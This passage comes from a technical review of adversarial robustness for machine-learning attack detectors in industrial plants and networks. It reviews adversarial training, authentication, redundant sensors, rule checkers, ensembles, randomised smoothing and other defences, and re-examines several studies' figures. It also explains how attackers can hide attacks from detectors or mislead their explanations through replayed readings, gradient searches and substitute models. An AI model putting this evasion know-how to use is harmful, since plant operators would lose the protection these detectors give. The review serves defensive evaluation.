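Explanations of a detector's verdict depend on the same readings and model as the verdict itself, so an attacker may be able to manipulate both. If the attacker hides an attack completely, the detector raises no alarm and there is nothing to explain. An attacker who can't prevent the alarm might still make the explanation point to the wrong component.

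An attack can make the wrong sensor look faulty even if the attacker doesn't intend it. Suppose the true readings are (0.50, 0.40, 0.70) and an attacker changes the first to 0.80. The network has learned that the first and third sensors rise together, so it returns (0.74, 0.41, 0.85). The squared differences between these values and the readings it received are 0.0036, 0.0001 and 0.0225. The third sensor accounts for 86% of the error, although its reading is true. An attacker who knows the model could deliberately use this effect to make an instrument that often fails look like the source of the problem. Zizzo and colleagues' attacker has already exploited the same relationships between sensors to silence alarms on sensors outside its control.

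Researchers have misled explanation methods in other fields. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, made tiny changes to images that greatly altered the explanation but left the classifier's label unchanged. Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, manipulated the model instead. Their biased classifier detected the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate and gave unbiased predictions for them, so the explanations hid its bias.

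Neither experiment involved an industrial detector, and an attacker in a plant can change fewer inputs than one who edits an image. But a dishonest supplier could use the second approach, so an owner who distrusts a vendor shouldn't accept the vendor's own explanations as proof of quality. Staff can limit the damage from a misleading explanation by using it only to decide where to look first, then checking the neighbouring instruments.

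### Pilot projects

Fung and colleagues recommend interactive pilot projects that show practitioners how a model works. In a pilot, the detector could run beside the existing alarms for several months without influencing the plant. Engineers could count its alarms, compare them with the maintenance log and see how it reacts when they open a valve or change a setpoint. Results from the owner's plant would address the distrust of vendors more directly than a benchmark score. A detector that reads a copy of the historian's data would be the easiest to try, for the regulatory reasons Eggers and Anderson describe.

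The owner has to run the pilot long enough to estimate the false-alarm rate. If false alarms occur independently and none appears in 30 days, the true rate could still be as high as one every ten days at the 95% confidence level. A summer pilot also can't show how many alarms the detector will raise in winter.

A quiet pilot provides even less evidence about how the detector handles attacks, since there will probably be none. The owner can test a copy of the detector on recorded or simulated attacks, including crude ones such as frozen and replayed readings. The owner can also ask operators to diagnose a mix of these attacks and ordinary faults, with an explanation in half of the cases, to see whether the explanations help them.

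## How much does adversarial training help?

If tests show that false readings can deceive a detector, its designers can train it on such readings. In adversarial training, software creates adversarial examples during training, and the network learns to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues later expressed the method as a min-max problem in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), and subsequent work on intrusion detectors builds on their version.

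### The worst permitted change

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues minimise the loss that remains after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input:

min_θ 𝔼_(x,y)∼D [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

As in the FGSM formula, x is an input, y is its correct answer and θ is the model's parameters. L is the loss, D is the source of the data, and 𝔼 is the average over D. δ is the attacker's change to x, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. Designers usually define S by a limit ε, so that no value in x can move by more than ε in either direction. The inner maximum represents an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum represents training against that attack.

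A traffic-based detector might use two features, each scaled from 0 to 1. It calculates z = 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1, converts z into a probability of attack, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and raises an alarm if p exceeds 0.5. A malicious flow with features (0.6, 0.5) gives a p of 0.60, so the detector flags it.

One training round begins with the inner search. If ε is 0.1, the worst permitted change lowers the first feature and raises the second, giving (0.5, 0.6). This reduces p to 0.45, so the detector misses the flow. The loss for a malicious flow, −ln p, rises from 0.51 to 0.80. The outer step then adjusts the three parameters slightly to lower this loss, for example from 4, −2 and −1 to 4.14, −1.84 and −0.73. This raises p for the altered flow to 0.56, and the detector flags it. The next round needs a new search because the worst change for the old parameters may not be the worst for the new ones.

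The update also raises p for a normal flow with the features (0.4, 0.4) from 0.45 to 0.55, which causes a false alarm. Training on normal flows counteracts this, but it can't always make the model classify both the normal flow and the malicious one correctly. With ε at 0.1, an attacker can move both flows to (0.5, 0.5), where no model can tell them apart. With ε at 0.05, the attacker can't move them to the same point. A small ε therefore covers few attacks, but a large one can reduce accuracy on unaltered data.

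For a real network, nobody can calculate the worst change directly from the formula, so Mądry and colleagues search for it with PGD. After each gradient step, PGD moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge of that range. To test whether this finds the worst case, they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. This suggests that other gradient methods won't find much worse changes, but they acknowledge that isolated ones may exist.

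The search slows training, because ten PGD steps require eleven gradient calculations for each update instead of one. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand attacks than to classify ordinary data, which could be a problem for a small model inside a PLC. The finished detector runs no slower than an ordinary one of the same size, because the search takes place only during training.

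Their best network for handwritten digits classified over 89% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, accuracy was 46%, or 64% when the attacker had no access to the model. Adversarial training helped a great deal on the easier task, but on the harder one an attacker with access to the model could still deceive the network on more than half the images.

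### Detectors trained only on normal operation

In a plant, the inner search often has no attack data to start from. An attacker hides an attack by altering the readings taken during it, but many process-based detectors are trained only on data from normal operation. Erba and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does not apply to such detectors, because the defender has no examples of the class "under attack".

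Flatscher, Stojanović and Özdenizci (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Anomaly Detection-Based IDS in OT Environments*, tried to get round this by altering normal readings instead. They trained an autoencoder for the BATADAL water network with this loss:

L = ‖X − Dec(Enc(X*))‖² + λ · ‖Enc(X*) − Enc(X)‖²

X is a set of normal readings, and X* is the same set after PGD has altered it. Enc compresses the readings into 18 numbers, and Dec turns those numbers back into readings. The first term is small if the network recovers the original readings from the altered ones. The second is small if X and X* compress to nearly the same numbers, and λ sets the weight of this second term.

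The method could help indirectly against concealment. In the earlier three-sensor example, an attack pushed the third reading to 0.90 when the network predicted about 0.70. An attacker might find a small change that makes an ordinary autoencoder reproduce the 0.90. A network trained to ignore such changes should still return about 0.70, so the error stays high until the attacker reports a value close to normal. But if the attacker reports 0.71, the readings look like normal operation, and a detector trained to flag them would also flag normal operation.

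Flatscher and colleagues compared this network with an ordinary autoencoder and with a variant that needs less computation because it trains on random noise instead of PGD changes. They then used PGD to try to hide 407 attack moments, assuming that the attacker had full knowledge of each model and varying how many inputs the attacker controlled. The table shows the average change needed, divided by the number of inputs, and the share of moments that the attacker failed to hide.

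| Inputs the attacker can change | Change needed, ordinary | Change needed, adversarial training | Not hidden, ordinary | Not hidden, adversarial training | Not hidden, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 (all) | 0.012 | 0.022 | 22.7% | 18.3% | 22.0% |
| 37 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 24.7% | 18.8% | 21.5% |
| 25 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 26.7% | 22.5% | 25.7% |
| 13 | 0.002 | 0.021 | 42.1% | 44.3% | 39.1% |
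| 1 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | 60.9% | 58.2% | 61.3% |

When the attacker could alter every input, adversarial training nearly doubled the average change needed to hide an attack, yet the attacker hid more moments than before. The share of failed attacks fell in four of the five settings, although the paper's conclusion gives three. Both results are possible because the average includes only changes that hid an attack, so it rises when the attacker also hides moments that require larger changes.

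Forcing an attacker to make larger changes also protects a plant only weakly, because false readings don't have to be close to the true ones. The share of failed attacks would be a better measure, but here it depends partly on how well the search method, PGD, works. Flatscher and colleagues set no limit on the size of the changes, so an attacker with all 51 inputs could use full replay, which hid attacks almost completely in Erba and colleagues' test on the same simulated network. The failures in the first row therefore show that PGD got stuck, as Flatscher and colleagues also observed, not that the attacks were impossible to hide.

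The adversarial training may have been too mild, because the network was probably trained on much smaller changes than an attacker would use. Each PGD step moved a reading by only 0.0000007, so moving it by 0.01 would have taken over 14,000 steps.

The F1 score on unaltered data was 0.668 for the ordinary autoencoder and 0.678 after adversarial training, a difference that Flatscher and colleagues attribute to chance. Designers can therefore adversarially train an autoencoder without attack data and without an obvious loss of ordinary performance, but the experiment gives little evidence that this stops attackers from concealing an attack. Training on altered normal readings should work better against an attacker who wants to cause false alarms, because it teaches the network to treat those readings as normal, but the researchers tested only concealment.

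### A near-complete recovery on network data

Designers of traffic-based detectors often have labelled attacks, so they can use adversarial training directly. In *Security of Machine Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Cyber Physical Systems* (2022), Jadidi, Pal and colleagues trained a neural network on IoT traffic from the Bot-IoT dataset and on Modbus records from another IoT dataset. They altered the test records with FGSM, then replaced 10% or 20% of the training records with altered ones and retrained the network.

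The paper reports that recall on Bot-IoT fell from 99.93% to 0.07% under attack. But its counts for the Modbus test set suggest that "recall" here means the share of normal records classified correctly. The class that the researchers call positive has 5,243 records, which is 30% of the 17,476 normal records, whereas 30% of the 13,886 attack records would be 4,166. The next table shows the results recalculated on this basis, assuming the same labelling for Bot-IoT. The retrained networks in the table are those retrained with 20% altered records.

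| Data | Test records | Attacks flagged | Normal records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot-IoT | Unaltered | 99.4% | 0.1% |
| Bot-IoT | Altered, ε = 0.2 | 91.2% | 99.9% |
| Bot-IoT | Altered, ε = 1 | 0.6% | 99.9% |
| Bot-IoT | Altered, after retraining | 99.4% | 0.1% |
| Modbus | Unaltered | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Modbus | Altered, ε = 0.2 | 53.3% | 8.5% |
| Modbus | Altered, ε = 1 | 4.9% | 100.0% |
| Modbus | Altered, after retraining | 74.5% | 0.5% |

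On this reading, the milder attack on Bot-IoT mainly caused false alarms and hid few attacks. Retraining restored the original performance on Bot-IoT, but on Modbus it brought the share of detected attacks back only to about three quarters, compared with 91.6% on unaltered records. The Modbus counts are the same with 10% altered records as with 20%, although another table in the paper gives precision and recall near zero for the 10% version.

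The recovery is probably much less impressive than it looks. The altered training records use an ε of 1, which moves every feature by its full range, and FGSM uses the correct label to choose the direction. In the two-feature example, it would move the malicious flow to (−0.4, 1.5) and the normal one to (1.4, −0.6), much further apart than the originals. A retrained network only has to learn these new positions, and a real attacker would not produce such traffic.

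Jadidi and colleagues tested the retrained networks only on this one kind of alteration. They give no results for unaltered records after retraining, so it is unknown whether retraining made the networks less accurate on ordinary traffic. There are also reasons to doubt the data. Bot-IoT had very few normal records, and the researchers generated artificial ones from them before dividing the data into training and test sets, so the test set may contain near-copies of training records. The Modbus network has eight inputs, and the paper's list of eight features includes the label marking each record as an attack or normal, so the network may have been given the answer as an input.

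### A second model that looks for altered readings

Jia and colleagues left their LSTM detector unchanged and trained two more classifiers, a small neural network and a random forest, to tell altered plant data from original data. Half of the examples were altered, so an accuracy of 0.50 is no better than guessing. This table gives the neural network's accuracy on SWaT.

| Training data | Test: sensors by 1% | Test: sensors by 10% | Test: sensors by 1%, and actuators | Test: sensors by 10%, and actuators |
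|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors by 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Sensors by 10% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Sensors by 1%, and actuators | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Sensors by 10%, and actuators | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the tests by Jia and colleagues, the classifiers failed mostly when the test changes were subtler than the training changes. A network trained on the subtlest kind, 1% on the sensors alone, also recognised most of the others. The random forest trained on the same data reached 0.99 in all four SWaT tests, and on WADI both classifiers scored 1.00 throughout. These results are more hopeful than the paper's conclusion that its attacks are generally difficult to detect this way unless the changes are large. Designers who use this defence should therefore include in the training data the smallest changes that could still deceive the detector.

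These tests also make the task easier than it would be in a plant. They changed each altered sensor reading by a fixed percentage, which may leave a recognisable pattern that an attacker could avoid by varying the size of the change. Nobody tried to deceive the classifiers themselves. Even with an accuracy of 0.99, a classifier could wrongly flag 1% of the seconds with unaltered data, adding to the detector's own false alarms.

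### Protecting the layers that react most

A more recent approach, by Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, combines adversarial training with a measure of how strongly each layer of the network reacts to altered inputs. For layer l, this vulnerability score is the average of

‖h_l(x*) − h_l(x)‖ / ‖h_l(x)‖

where h_l(x) is the layer's output for the original input and h_l(x*) its output for the altered one. A score of 0.15 means that the alteration changes the layer's output by 15%. The researchers add these scores to the loss, each multiplied by a weight that the network adjusts during training. They intended this to direct more protection to the more vulnerable layers.

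One study compared its method, LARAR, with an ordinary network and an existing form of adversarial training on UNSW-NB15, a dataset of general network traffic. The figures are accuracies. In the transfer test, the attacker prepared the adversarial examples on a different model from the one under attack.

| Training | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 12.5% | 8.9% | 15.3% |
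| Adversarial | 94.9% | 27.0% | 28.7% | 38.3% |
| LARAR | 95.0% | 31.5% | 33.2% | 42.5% |

Adversarial training roughly tripled accuracy under PGD without reducing it on unaltered data, and LARAR added another 4.5 percentage points. The detector still misclassified about two thirds of altered records, while random guessing between attacks and normal traffic would misclassify only half, so it would be of little use while an attacker is altering records.

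The test probably also overstates the protection. PGD did less damage than FGSM to both defended networks, although it should do at least as much with the same limit because it can take many steps. This is probably because its steps were too small. FGSM moved every value by 0.3, while PGD started at a random point and took ten steps of 0.01, which move a value by at most 0.1 from there. A longer search would probably have reduced accuracy further.

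It is also unclear why LARAR did better. During training, both layer weights fell from 1 to about −19. With a negative weight, a higher vulnerability score lowers the loss, so this term trains the network to react more strongly to altered inputs. The scores still fell, so other parts of the loss must have caused the drop. In a separate comparison, the layer weighting accounted for about two percentage points of the gain, which may be chance variation between training runs.

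A pass through the training data took 1.2 minutes for the ordinary network, 2.8 with adversarial training and 3.3 with LARAR. The ordinary network had twice as many hidden units as the LARAR network, so the increase would probably be larger if the networks were the same size. All three took 0.8 milliseconds to classify an input.

### Why the gains shrink against a better attack

Adversarial training prepares a network only for the changes in S. If designers train a process-based detector with ε at 0.05, the training covers false values between 0.85 and 0.95 for a true reading of 0.90, but the attacker in the earlier example reports 0.71. Raising ε to 0.19 for every sensor would include that value but would also make many normal and abnormal states indistinguishable. Permitting large changes to a few sensors, such as those connected to one PLC, would be more realistic. None of the four detector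 studies trained its models that way.

The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites several studies in which PGD training protected mainly against the types of attack used in training. No choice of S helps if the result is falsified after the network computes it, for example by a hardware Trojan.

An attacker can also stay within S and search more cleverly. Some defences make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. If the detector's score is flat around the current readings and drops sharply a little further away, PGD has no slope to follow, even though there is a change that would hide the attack. The attacker can then try different values one at a time, as Erba and colleagues' white-box search does, or use the gradient of a substitute model. If the owner has added a second classifier like Jia and colleagues', the attacker can look for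 readings that deceive both.

A convincing evaluation must therefore attack the finished defence. The evaluators first decide which values the attacker can change and what the attacker knows. They then calculate new false readings to deceive the complete detector, including its threshold, averaging window and any additional classifier. They need several search methods, including at least one that doesn't use gradients, and should count an attack as hidden if any method hides it. If three methods each hide 30% of attacks, an attacker who can choose between them may hide up to 90%.

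The evaluators should also test changes absent from the training, such as frozen sensors, replayed readings and large changes to a few values. They have to set the defended and undefended detectors to the same false-positive rate on unaltered data, because a detector that raises more alarms will catch more altered attacks without being harder to deceive. Training each detector several times would show how much of the difference between them is due to chance.

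Two simple checks can show that a search is too weak. First, an attacker should never do worse when allowed more steps or larger changes, but Nasir and colleagues' results fail this check. Second, an attacker who controls every input without limit should always succeed, which is not the case in Flatscher and colleagues' results.

| Work | New attack on the defended model? | Changes unlike those in training | Main weakness of the test |
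|---|---|---|---|
| Flatscher and colleagues | Yes, with full knowledge | Larger changes, fewer inputs | A single search method, which sometimes got stuck |
| Jadidi and colleagues | None described | None | A one-step attack that moves each feature by its full range |
| Jia and colleagues | No | Other sizes, with or without actuators | The attacker ignores the added classifiers |
| Nasir and colleagues | Yes, with full knowledge | None | PGD does less damage than FGSM |

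None of the four studies meets this standard. Nasir and colleagues list adaptive attacks as future work. Flatscher and colleagues came closest, attacking each model with full knowledge and no limit on the changes, and found the least benefit. Jadidi and colleagues used one of the weakest tests and reported an almost complete recovery on one dataset. This pattern could be a coincidence, since the studies use different data and models, but one would also expect it if weak tests overstate the benefit of adversarial training.

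## Which other defences make deception harder?

Adversarial training changes how a model responds to false data but does not stop an attacker from sending it. Other defences try to limit the attacker, for example by preventing them from falsifying a reading unnoticed, controlling enough sensors to deceive the detector, or getting feedback that reveals how it reacts.

### Authenticated readings

With authentication, the sender and the receiver of a reading share a secret key. The sender uses it to calculate a short code, called a message authentication code (MAC), and attaches the code to the message:

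code = MAC(key, counter, reading)

The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the two codes differ. An attacker who changes 0.90 to 0.71 on the network can't produce the matching code without the key. The counter rises with every message, so the receiver also rejects a replayed one.

A message authentication code protects a reading only on the path between the two devices that hold the key. If a PLC attaches the code, malware inside the PLC can attach a valid code to a false value. If the SCADA system checks the code and stores only the reading, an intruder in the historian can still change it.

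Old equipment makes authentication expensive, because much of it can't calculate the codes itself. An owner could connect a small gateway to an old PLC to add the codes, but this leaves the link from the sensor to the PLC unprotected. Many older sensors report their value as an electric current, which can't carry a code. Staff also have to manage the keys, and an expired key or a broken gateway would make true readings unusable. Erba and colleagues mention such costs but don't estimate them.

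Authenticating a few signals may help an owner who can't authenticate them all. On BATADAL, replay deceived the LSTM and convolutional detectors only when it covered at least 40 of the 43 variables, so authenticating four would leave the attacker with too few. But authenticating a few signals would do little against an attacker who needs fewer of them. On WADI, the white-box attacker did as well with 15 of the 82 sensors as with all of them, and the black-box attacker did slightly better with three well-chosen sensors than with all 82. The owner would have to authenticate the sensors most useful to the attacker, who could then switch to the next best ones.

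### A second measurement on a separate path

A second sensor can expose a false reading without any cryptography. Suppose a tank has two level sensors and the second one reports to the detector over its own cable. The attacker changes the first reading from 0.90 to 0.71, but the second still shows 0.90. If the detector raises an alarm whenever the two differ by more than 0.05, the attacker has to control both paths or keep the false reading within 0.05 of the second sensor's.

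The benefit of a second sensor depends on its readings travelling by a separate path. If both sensors are connected to the same PLC, an attacker in that PLC must falsify two values instead of one, which is hardly more difficult. An attacker who has taken over the SCADA system controls both readings if both pass through it.

Extra sensors also drift and break. When two sensors disagree, operators can't tell which one is wrong. With three, the detector can use the middle value, and an attacker must control two of the sensors to move that value far. Few owners could afford three sensors for every measurement, so they would probably start with the levels and pressures that can cause the most damage.

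The SCADA system can also test whether the readings reflect what the plant is doing. For example, it could open a valve slightly at a random moment and check that the flow rises. Replayed readings would not show the change. Erba and colleagues excluded such probing from their experiments by assuming a passive SCADA system. Probing disturbs the process a little each time, and an attacker who can read the commands could calculate the expected response.

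Another defence, fingerprinting, analyses the characteristic noise of each sensor and of the process for signs of spoofing (Hu, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025, *Developing a Strong CPS Defender*). A frozen reading has no noise, so fingerprinting should easily expose it. A replayed reading would be much harder to recognise because it contains the sensor's own recorded noise.

### Rules that a false state must satisfy

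A rule checker needs no new instruments and can force an attacker to falsify more values. For example, the earlier SWaT rule requires the inlet valve to be open when the level in the first tank is at or below 500 mm. If the true level is 450 mm and an attacker has closed the valve, the rule raises an alarm. The attacker can avoid the alarm by reporting a level of 600 mm, where the rule does not apply. But a second rule might compare changes in the level with the flows into and out of the tank. The attacker would then have to falsify a flow as well, or make the false level fall at a rate that matches the measured flows.

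The rules can't stop an attacker who controls enough values to satisfy all of them, as Jia and colleagues found when their attacker adjusted the data to satisfy them. Full replay should also pass most rules, because the recorded readings come from a plant that met them.

Where the rules run also matters. A checker that reads from the historian receives the same false values as the neural detector. If the attacker falsifies readings after they leave the PLC, a rule inside the PLC still uses the true ones. Its alarm needs a route to the operators that the attacker doesn't control, such as a lamp or siren wired directly to the PLC. Running the rule inside the PLC doesn't help if the attacker falsifies the readings before they reach it.

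### Filters in front of the model

Several defences try to remove or recognise altered inputs without changing the plant. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, review such filters for network detectors. One kind rounds the inputs so that small changes disappear. Their reported results vary between datasets and classifiers, and some gains in robustness come with lower accuracy.

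Rounding is a weak defence against false sensor readings. If the filter rounds to the nearest 0.05, a change from 0.90 to 0.71 becomes a change from 0.90 to 0.70, which is just as effective. Rounding may not stop many small changes either. If an attacker raises 82 readings by 0.01 each, about one in five crosses a rounding boundary and jumps by 0.05, so the average change is still about 0.01.

Another kind of filter detects suspicious inputs and cleans them with an autoencoder before classification. This could be counterproductive in a plant, because Erba and colleagues' black-box attacker uses the same kind of autoencoder to make abnormal readings look normal. The filter would have to keep the original readings and raise an alarm when it changes them a lot, which would make it another reconstruction-based detector.

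### Combining several models

An attacker who deceives one model may not deceive six. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, combine a neural network, a linear model and four models based on decision trees. Besides classifying each network flow, the system calculates a suspicion score:

score = α·H + β·D + γ·A

H measures how uncertain the combined prediction is, D how much the six models disagree, and A how far the flow lies from normal traffic. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1. As an example of D, if three models give a 0.9 probability of attack and three give 0.1, the variance is 0.16, whereas it would be zero if all six agreed. The system first uses A to guess the type of manipulation, then recalculates the score with weights suited to that type and changes how much each model counts in the vote.

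The researchers tested AMDS on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset of general network traffic with 77 features. The table shows accuracy for the same six models with a simple vote, with adversarial training and with AMDS.

| Traffic | Simple vote | Adversarial training | AMDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.3% | 99.3% | 96.3% |
| Five gradient-type attacks, average | 92.5% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Random noise on every feature | 54.5% | 53.4% | 83.8% |
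| The same relative shift on every feature | 49.1% | 48.9% | 55.2% |
| All seven alterations | 80.9% | 80.3% | 84.8% |

AMDS's overall gain comes entirely from the noise and the shift, neither of which was designed to deceive the models. It did slightly worse than the simple vote on the other five attacks and made more than twice as many errors on unaltered traffic. On UNSW-NB15, a second dataset, its accuracy under attack was 52.7%, compared with 52.9% for the simple vote.

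Olukola and Rahimi tested two variants of an attacker who knew the defence, and report a success rate of 4.2% for the stronger one. This is weak evidence for AMDS, because the simple vote was more accurate under the same attack (95.8%, compared with 94.4% for AMDS). The attacker's search also failed to lower the suspicion score at all, which suggests that the search was weak. The score flagged only 3.1% of the flows altered in this attack and 2.4% of those altered with FGSM, although the researchers had set its threshold to accept false alarms on 10% of unaltered traffic. They caution that the test is not a formal guarantee and that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

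Combining models would probably help even less against false sensor readings if all the models receive the same values. Erba and colleagues' black-box method deceived three different neural network designs without any adjustment.

### Noise to mislead the attacker

Ennaji and colleagues also propose their own defence, Adaptive Feature Poisoning (AFP), which is designed to deny the attacker useful feedback. They assume an outsider who sends slightly different traffic each time and infers the detector's reaction from signs such as its response time. When AFP detects a change in these signs, it adds random noise to the features that have moved furthest from their usual values, to mislead the attacker about the detector's behaviour.

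The researchers tested AFP with a random forest on CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

| Attack | Accuracy without AFP | Accuracy with AFP | Recall without AFP | Recall with AFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual probing | 85.2% | 89.1% | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Examples transferred from another model | 25.5% | 61.5% | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Search for the decision boundary (100 flows) | 17.0% | 90.0% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

With AFP, the detector caught fewer attacks in all three tests, although Ennaji and colleagues conclude that AFP makes it more robust. Accuracy rose because the detector wrongly flagged less benign traffic, which makes up most of the data. Attacks account for 143,849 of the 1,314,720 flows, so a program that labelled everything benign would also reach 89.1% accuracy. The researchers didn't test AFP against an attacker who knew about it.

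An industrial detector may have little need for a defence that adds noise to its inputs, since an outsider normally can't see what it flags. Keeping its alerts and response times off the plant network would achieve much the same result.

### What a certificate guarantees

The defences described so far may fail against an attack that nobody has tried. Certified robustness instead provides a mathematical proof that no change up to a certain size can alter the detector's verdict. The usual method for neural networks is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the detector on each copy and takes the majority vote as the verdict.

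A small change to the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the copies could have come from either input. The vote can therefore change only by a limited amount. For two classes and normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, no change δ can overturn the verdict if

√(Σ δ_i²) < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the probability that a noisy copy receives the majority verdict and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The software can only estimate p from a sample, so it uses a cautious lower limit, and the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

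Suppose a plant has 82 sensors, scaled from 0 to 1, and σ is 0.05. If the detector flags all 200 noisy copies as an attack, p is at least 0.966 with 99.9% confidence, and the limit on the change is about 0.091. The attacker can't hide the attack by moving one reading by 0.09, or by shifting all 82 readings by 0.01, because the combined change, √(82 × 0.01²), is just under 0.091. But the guarantee doesn't cover changing one reading from 0.90 to 0.71, a change of 0.19. Even if the detector flagged all of 10,000 copies, the limit would rise only to 0.16.

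More noise would extend the guarantee to larger changes but make the detector worse. Covering a change of 0.19 with 200 copies requires a σ of about 0.10. The detector in the earlier example relied on differences of 0.01 to 0.02 between normal readings and their reproductions, which noise of that size would hide. Even a σ of 0.05 can add 0.0025 to the reconstruction error, more than the alarm threshold of 0.001. Designers would have to raise the threshold, and the detector would then miss more attacks.

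A certificate also doesn't show that the verdict is right. A detector that always returned "safe" would have a certificate for every input. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of inputs whose verdict is both correct and certified.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies the method to network traffic, with a σ of 0.25. The researchers also attacked the smoothed classifier with examples made against a different model. In every test, the share of correct verdicts that the attack left unchanged was higher than the certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points. They conclude that the guarantee is conservative. But that share leaves out inputs that the classifier had misjudged before the attack, while certified accuracy counts all inputs. Transferred examples are also a fairly weak attack, so the gap doesn't show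 how much an attacker with full knowledge could achieve.

Other certificates apply when the attacker can change only a limited number of inputs, but by any amount. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) describes methods that divide a file into chunks and base the verdict on the separate chunks. If each chunk has one vote, an attacker who alters one chunk can change only one vote, however large the alteration.

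A design better suited to a plant would train a separate detector for each of seven PLCs and raise an alarm when at least two detectors flag an attack. If an attack shows up in the readings of three PLCs, an attacker who controls one of them can't prevent the alarm. However, each detector could not use the correlations between PLCs, which often expose a partial replay. An attack whose effects appear at only one PLC would never raise an alarm. No one appears to have tested this arrangement on plant data.

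### Training against an automated attacker

Hu and colleagues try to strengthen a detector by repeatedly attacking it. Their system, Evo-Defender, uses a genetic algorithm to find changes to sensors, actuators and control settings that could disrupt a plant. It carries out each attack, collects the data that the detector misjudged and retrains the detector on them. It keeps a small set of representative older data so that the detector can still recognise earlier attacks.

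Evo-Defender was tested on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and on a real robot arm that stacks plastic blocks, and was compared with three prediction-based neural detectors. The table shows the results for attacks not included in Evo-Defender's training.

| System | Detector | Attacks detected | Recordings with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | Evo-Defender | 89 of 103 | 7 of 103 |
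| Chemical plant | Three prediction-based detectors | 103 of 103 | 36 to 38 of 103 |
| Robot arm | Evo-Defender | 38 of 44 | 0 of 44 |
| Robot arm | Three prediction-based detectors | 5 to 14 of 44 | 0 of 44 |

Evo-Defender clearly improved detection on the robot arm. On the chemical plant, it raised far fewer false alarms but missed 14 attacks that the other detectors caught. A higher threshold might have given the prediction-based detectors a similar balance between false alarms and missed attacks.

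The same search program generated both the training and test attacks, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks may not represent everything an intelligent attacker could do. The program also favours attacks that push readings far from their normal range, while an attacker who wants to hide keeps the reported readings close to normal. Evo-Defender's results are therefore evidence that it detects new disruptions, but not that it detects attacks designed to be hidden.

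To reduce false alarms from ageing instruments, the researchers trained the detector to tolerate offsets of up to four standard deviations on as many as ten sensors or actuators. This tolerance might help such an attacker, who could try to keep false readings within that range.

The method also needs a system that can survive hundreds of attacks. Over 90% of the attacks on the simulated chemical plant forced a shutdown. Operators can easily reset a robot arm, but the owner of a waterworks would need to run the attacks on an accurate simulator.

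### Keeping a system running after a compromise

Some attacks will get through any defence, so researchers have also studied how a damaged system can continue safely. *RobResilience* (Imrell, Miotto and colleagues, 2026) implements a method for deciding whether a robot under attack can finish its task. A detector first supplies a list of compromised devices. The software then checks whether the robot can do the task without them and whether its estimated performance is still acceptable. If either check fails, the software looks for a repair that would let the robot pass both, and stops the robot if there is none.

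The performance estimate is

ψ = e^−(a·m + b·n)

where m is the number of compromised devices that the task requires, n is the number of other compromised devices, and a and b set how much each kind matters. In one test, an attacker disabled both arms of a simulated robot that only had to drive to a destination. With b at 0.2, ψ fell to 0.67, below the limit of 0.72, and the robot stopped. When the software could repair one arm, ψ rose to about 0.82 and the robot finished its task.

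Imrell and colleagues ran eight such scenarios to check that the program follows its formal definitions. It mostly did, although the paper's text and summary table contradict each other on whether the robot completed one of the tasks. The scenarios don't show how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers assumed that the detector finds every compromised device and that every available repair succeeds.

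They also assumed that nobody can tamper with the detector. If false readings or a hardware Trojan keep a device off the list, the software treats it as healthy. The method can limit the damage from an attack the detector has found, but it does not make the detector harder to deceive.

### Measured and argued protection

The next table compares the defences in this and earlier sections. "Measured" means researchers tested the defence against that kind of deception, and "argued" means its benefit is supported only by reasoning. A dash means the defence doesn't address the problem.

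| Defence | False readings | Altered traffic | Poisoning | Hardware Trojans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated messages | Argued | Argued, for messages changed or injected on the network | Argued, if the attacker falsifies readings on the network | – |
| Independent sensors | Argued | – | Argued | – |
| Rule checker | Measured: caught 88% of altered data until the attacker adapted | – | Argued: retraining the detector leaves the rules unchanged | Argued, if the rules run on another device |
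| Input filters | Argued, for small changes only | Measured: mixed results | – | – |
| Several models together | Argued, but one method deceived three designs | Measured: a gain on one dataset, none on another | Measured on artificial signals: 62 poisoned samples needed instead of 5 or 8 | Argued, with chips from independent suppliers |
| Noise to mislead the attacker | – | Measured: the detector caught fewer attacks | – | – |
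| Randomised smoothing | Argued, for small changes only | Measured, against transferred examples | – | – |
| Adversarial training | Measured: no clear benefit against concealment | Measured: partial protection | – | – |
| Evolutionary training | Measured, but not against concealment | – | – | – |
| Stricter settings and checks on training data | – | – | Measured for lower thresholds and longer sequences, otherwise argued | – |
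| Repeating the calculation on a trusted computer | – | – | – | Argued |

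## Should a detector only advise, or may it act?

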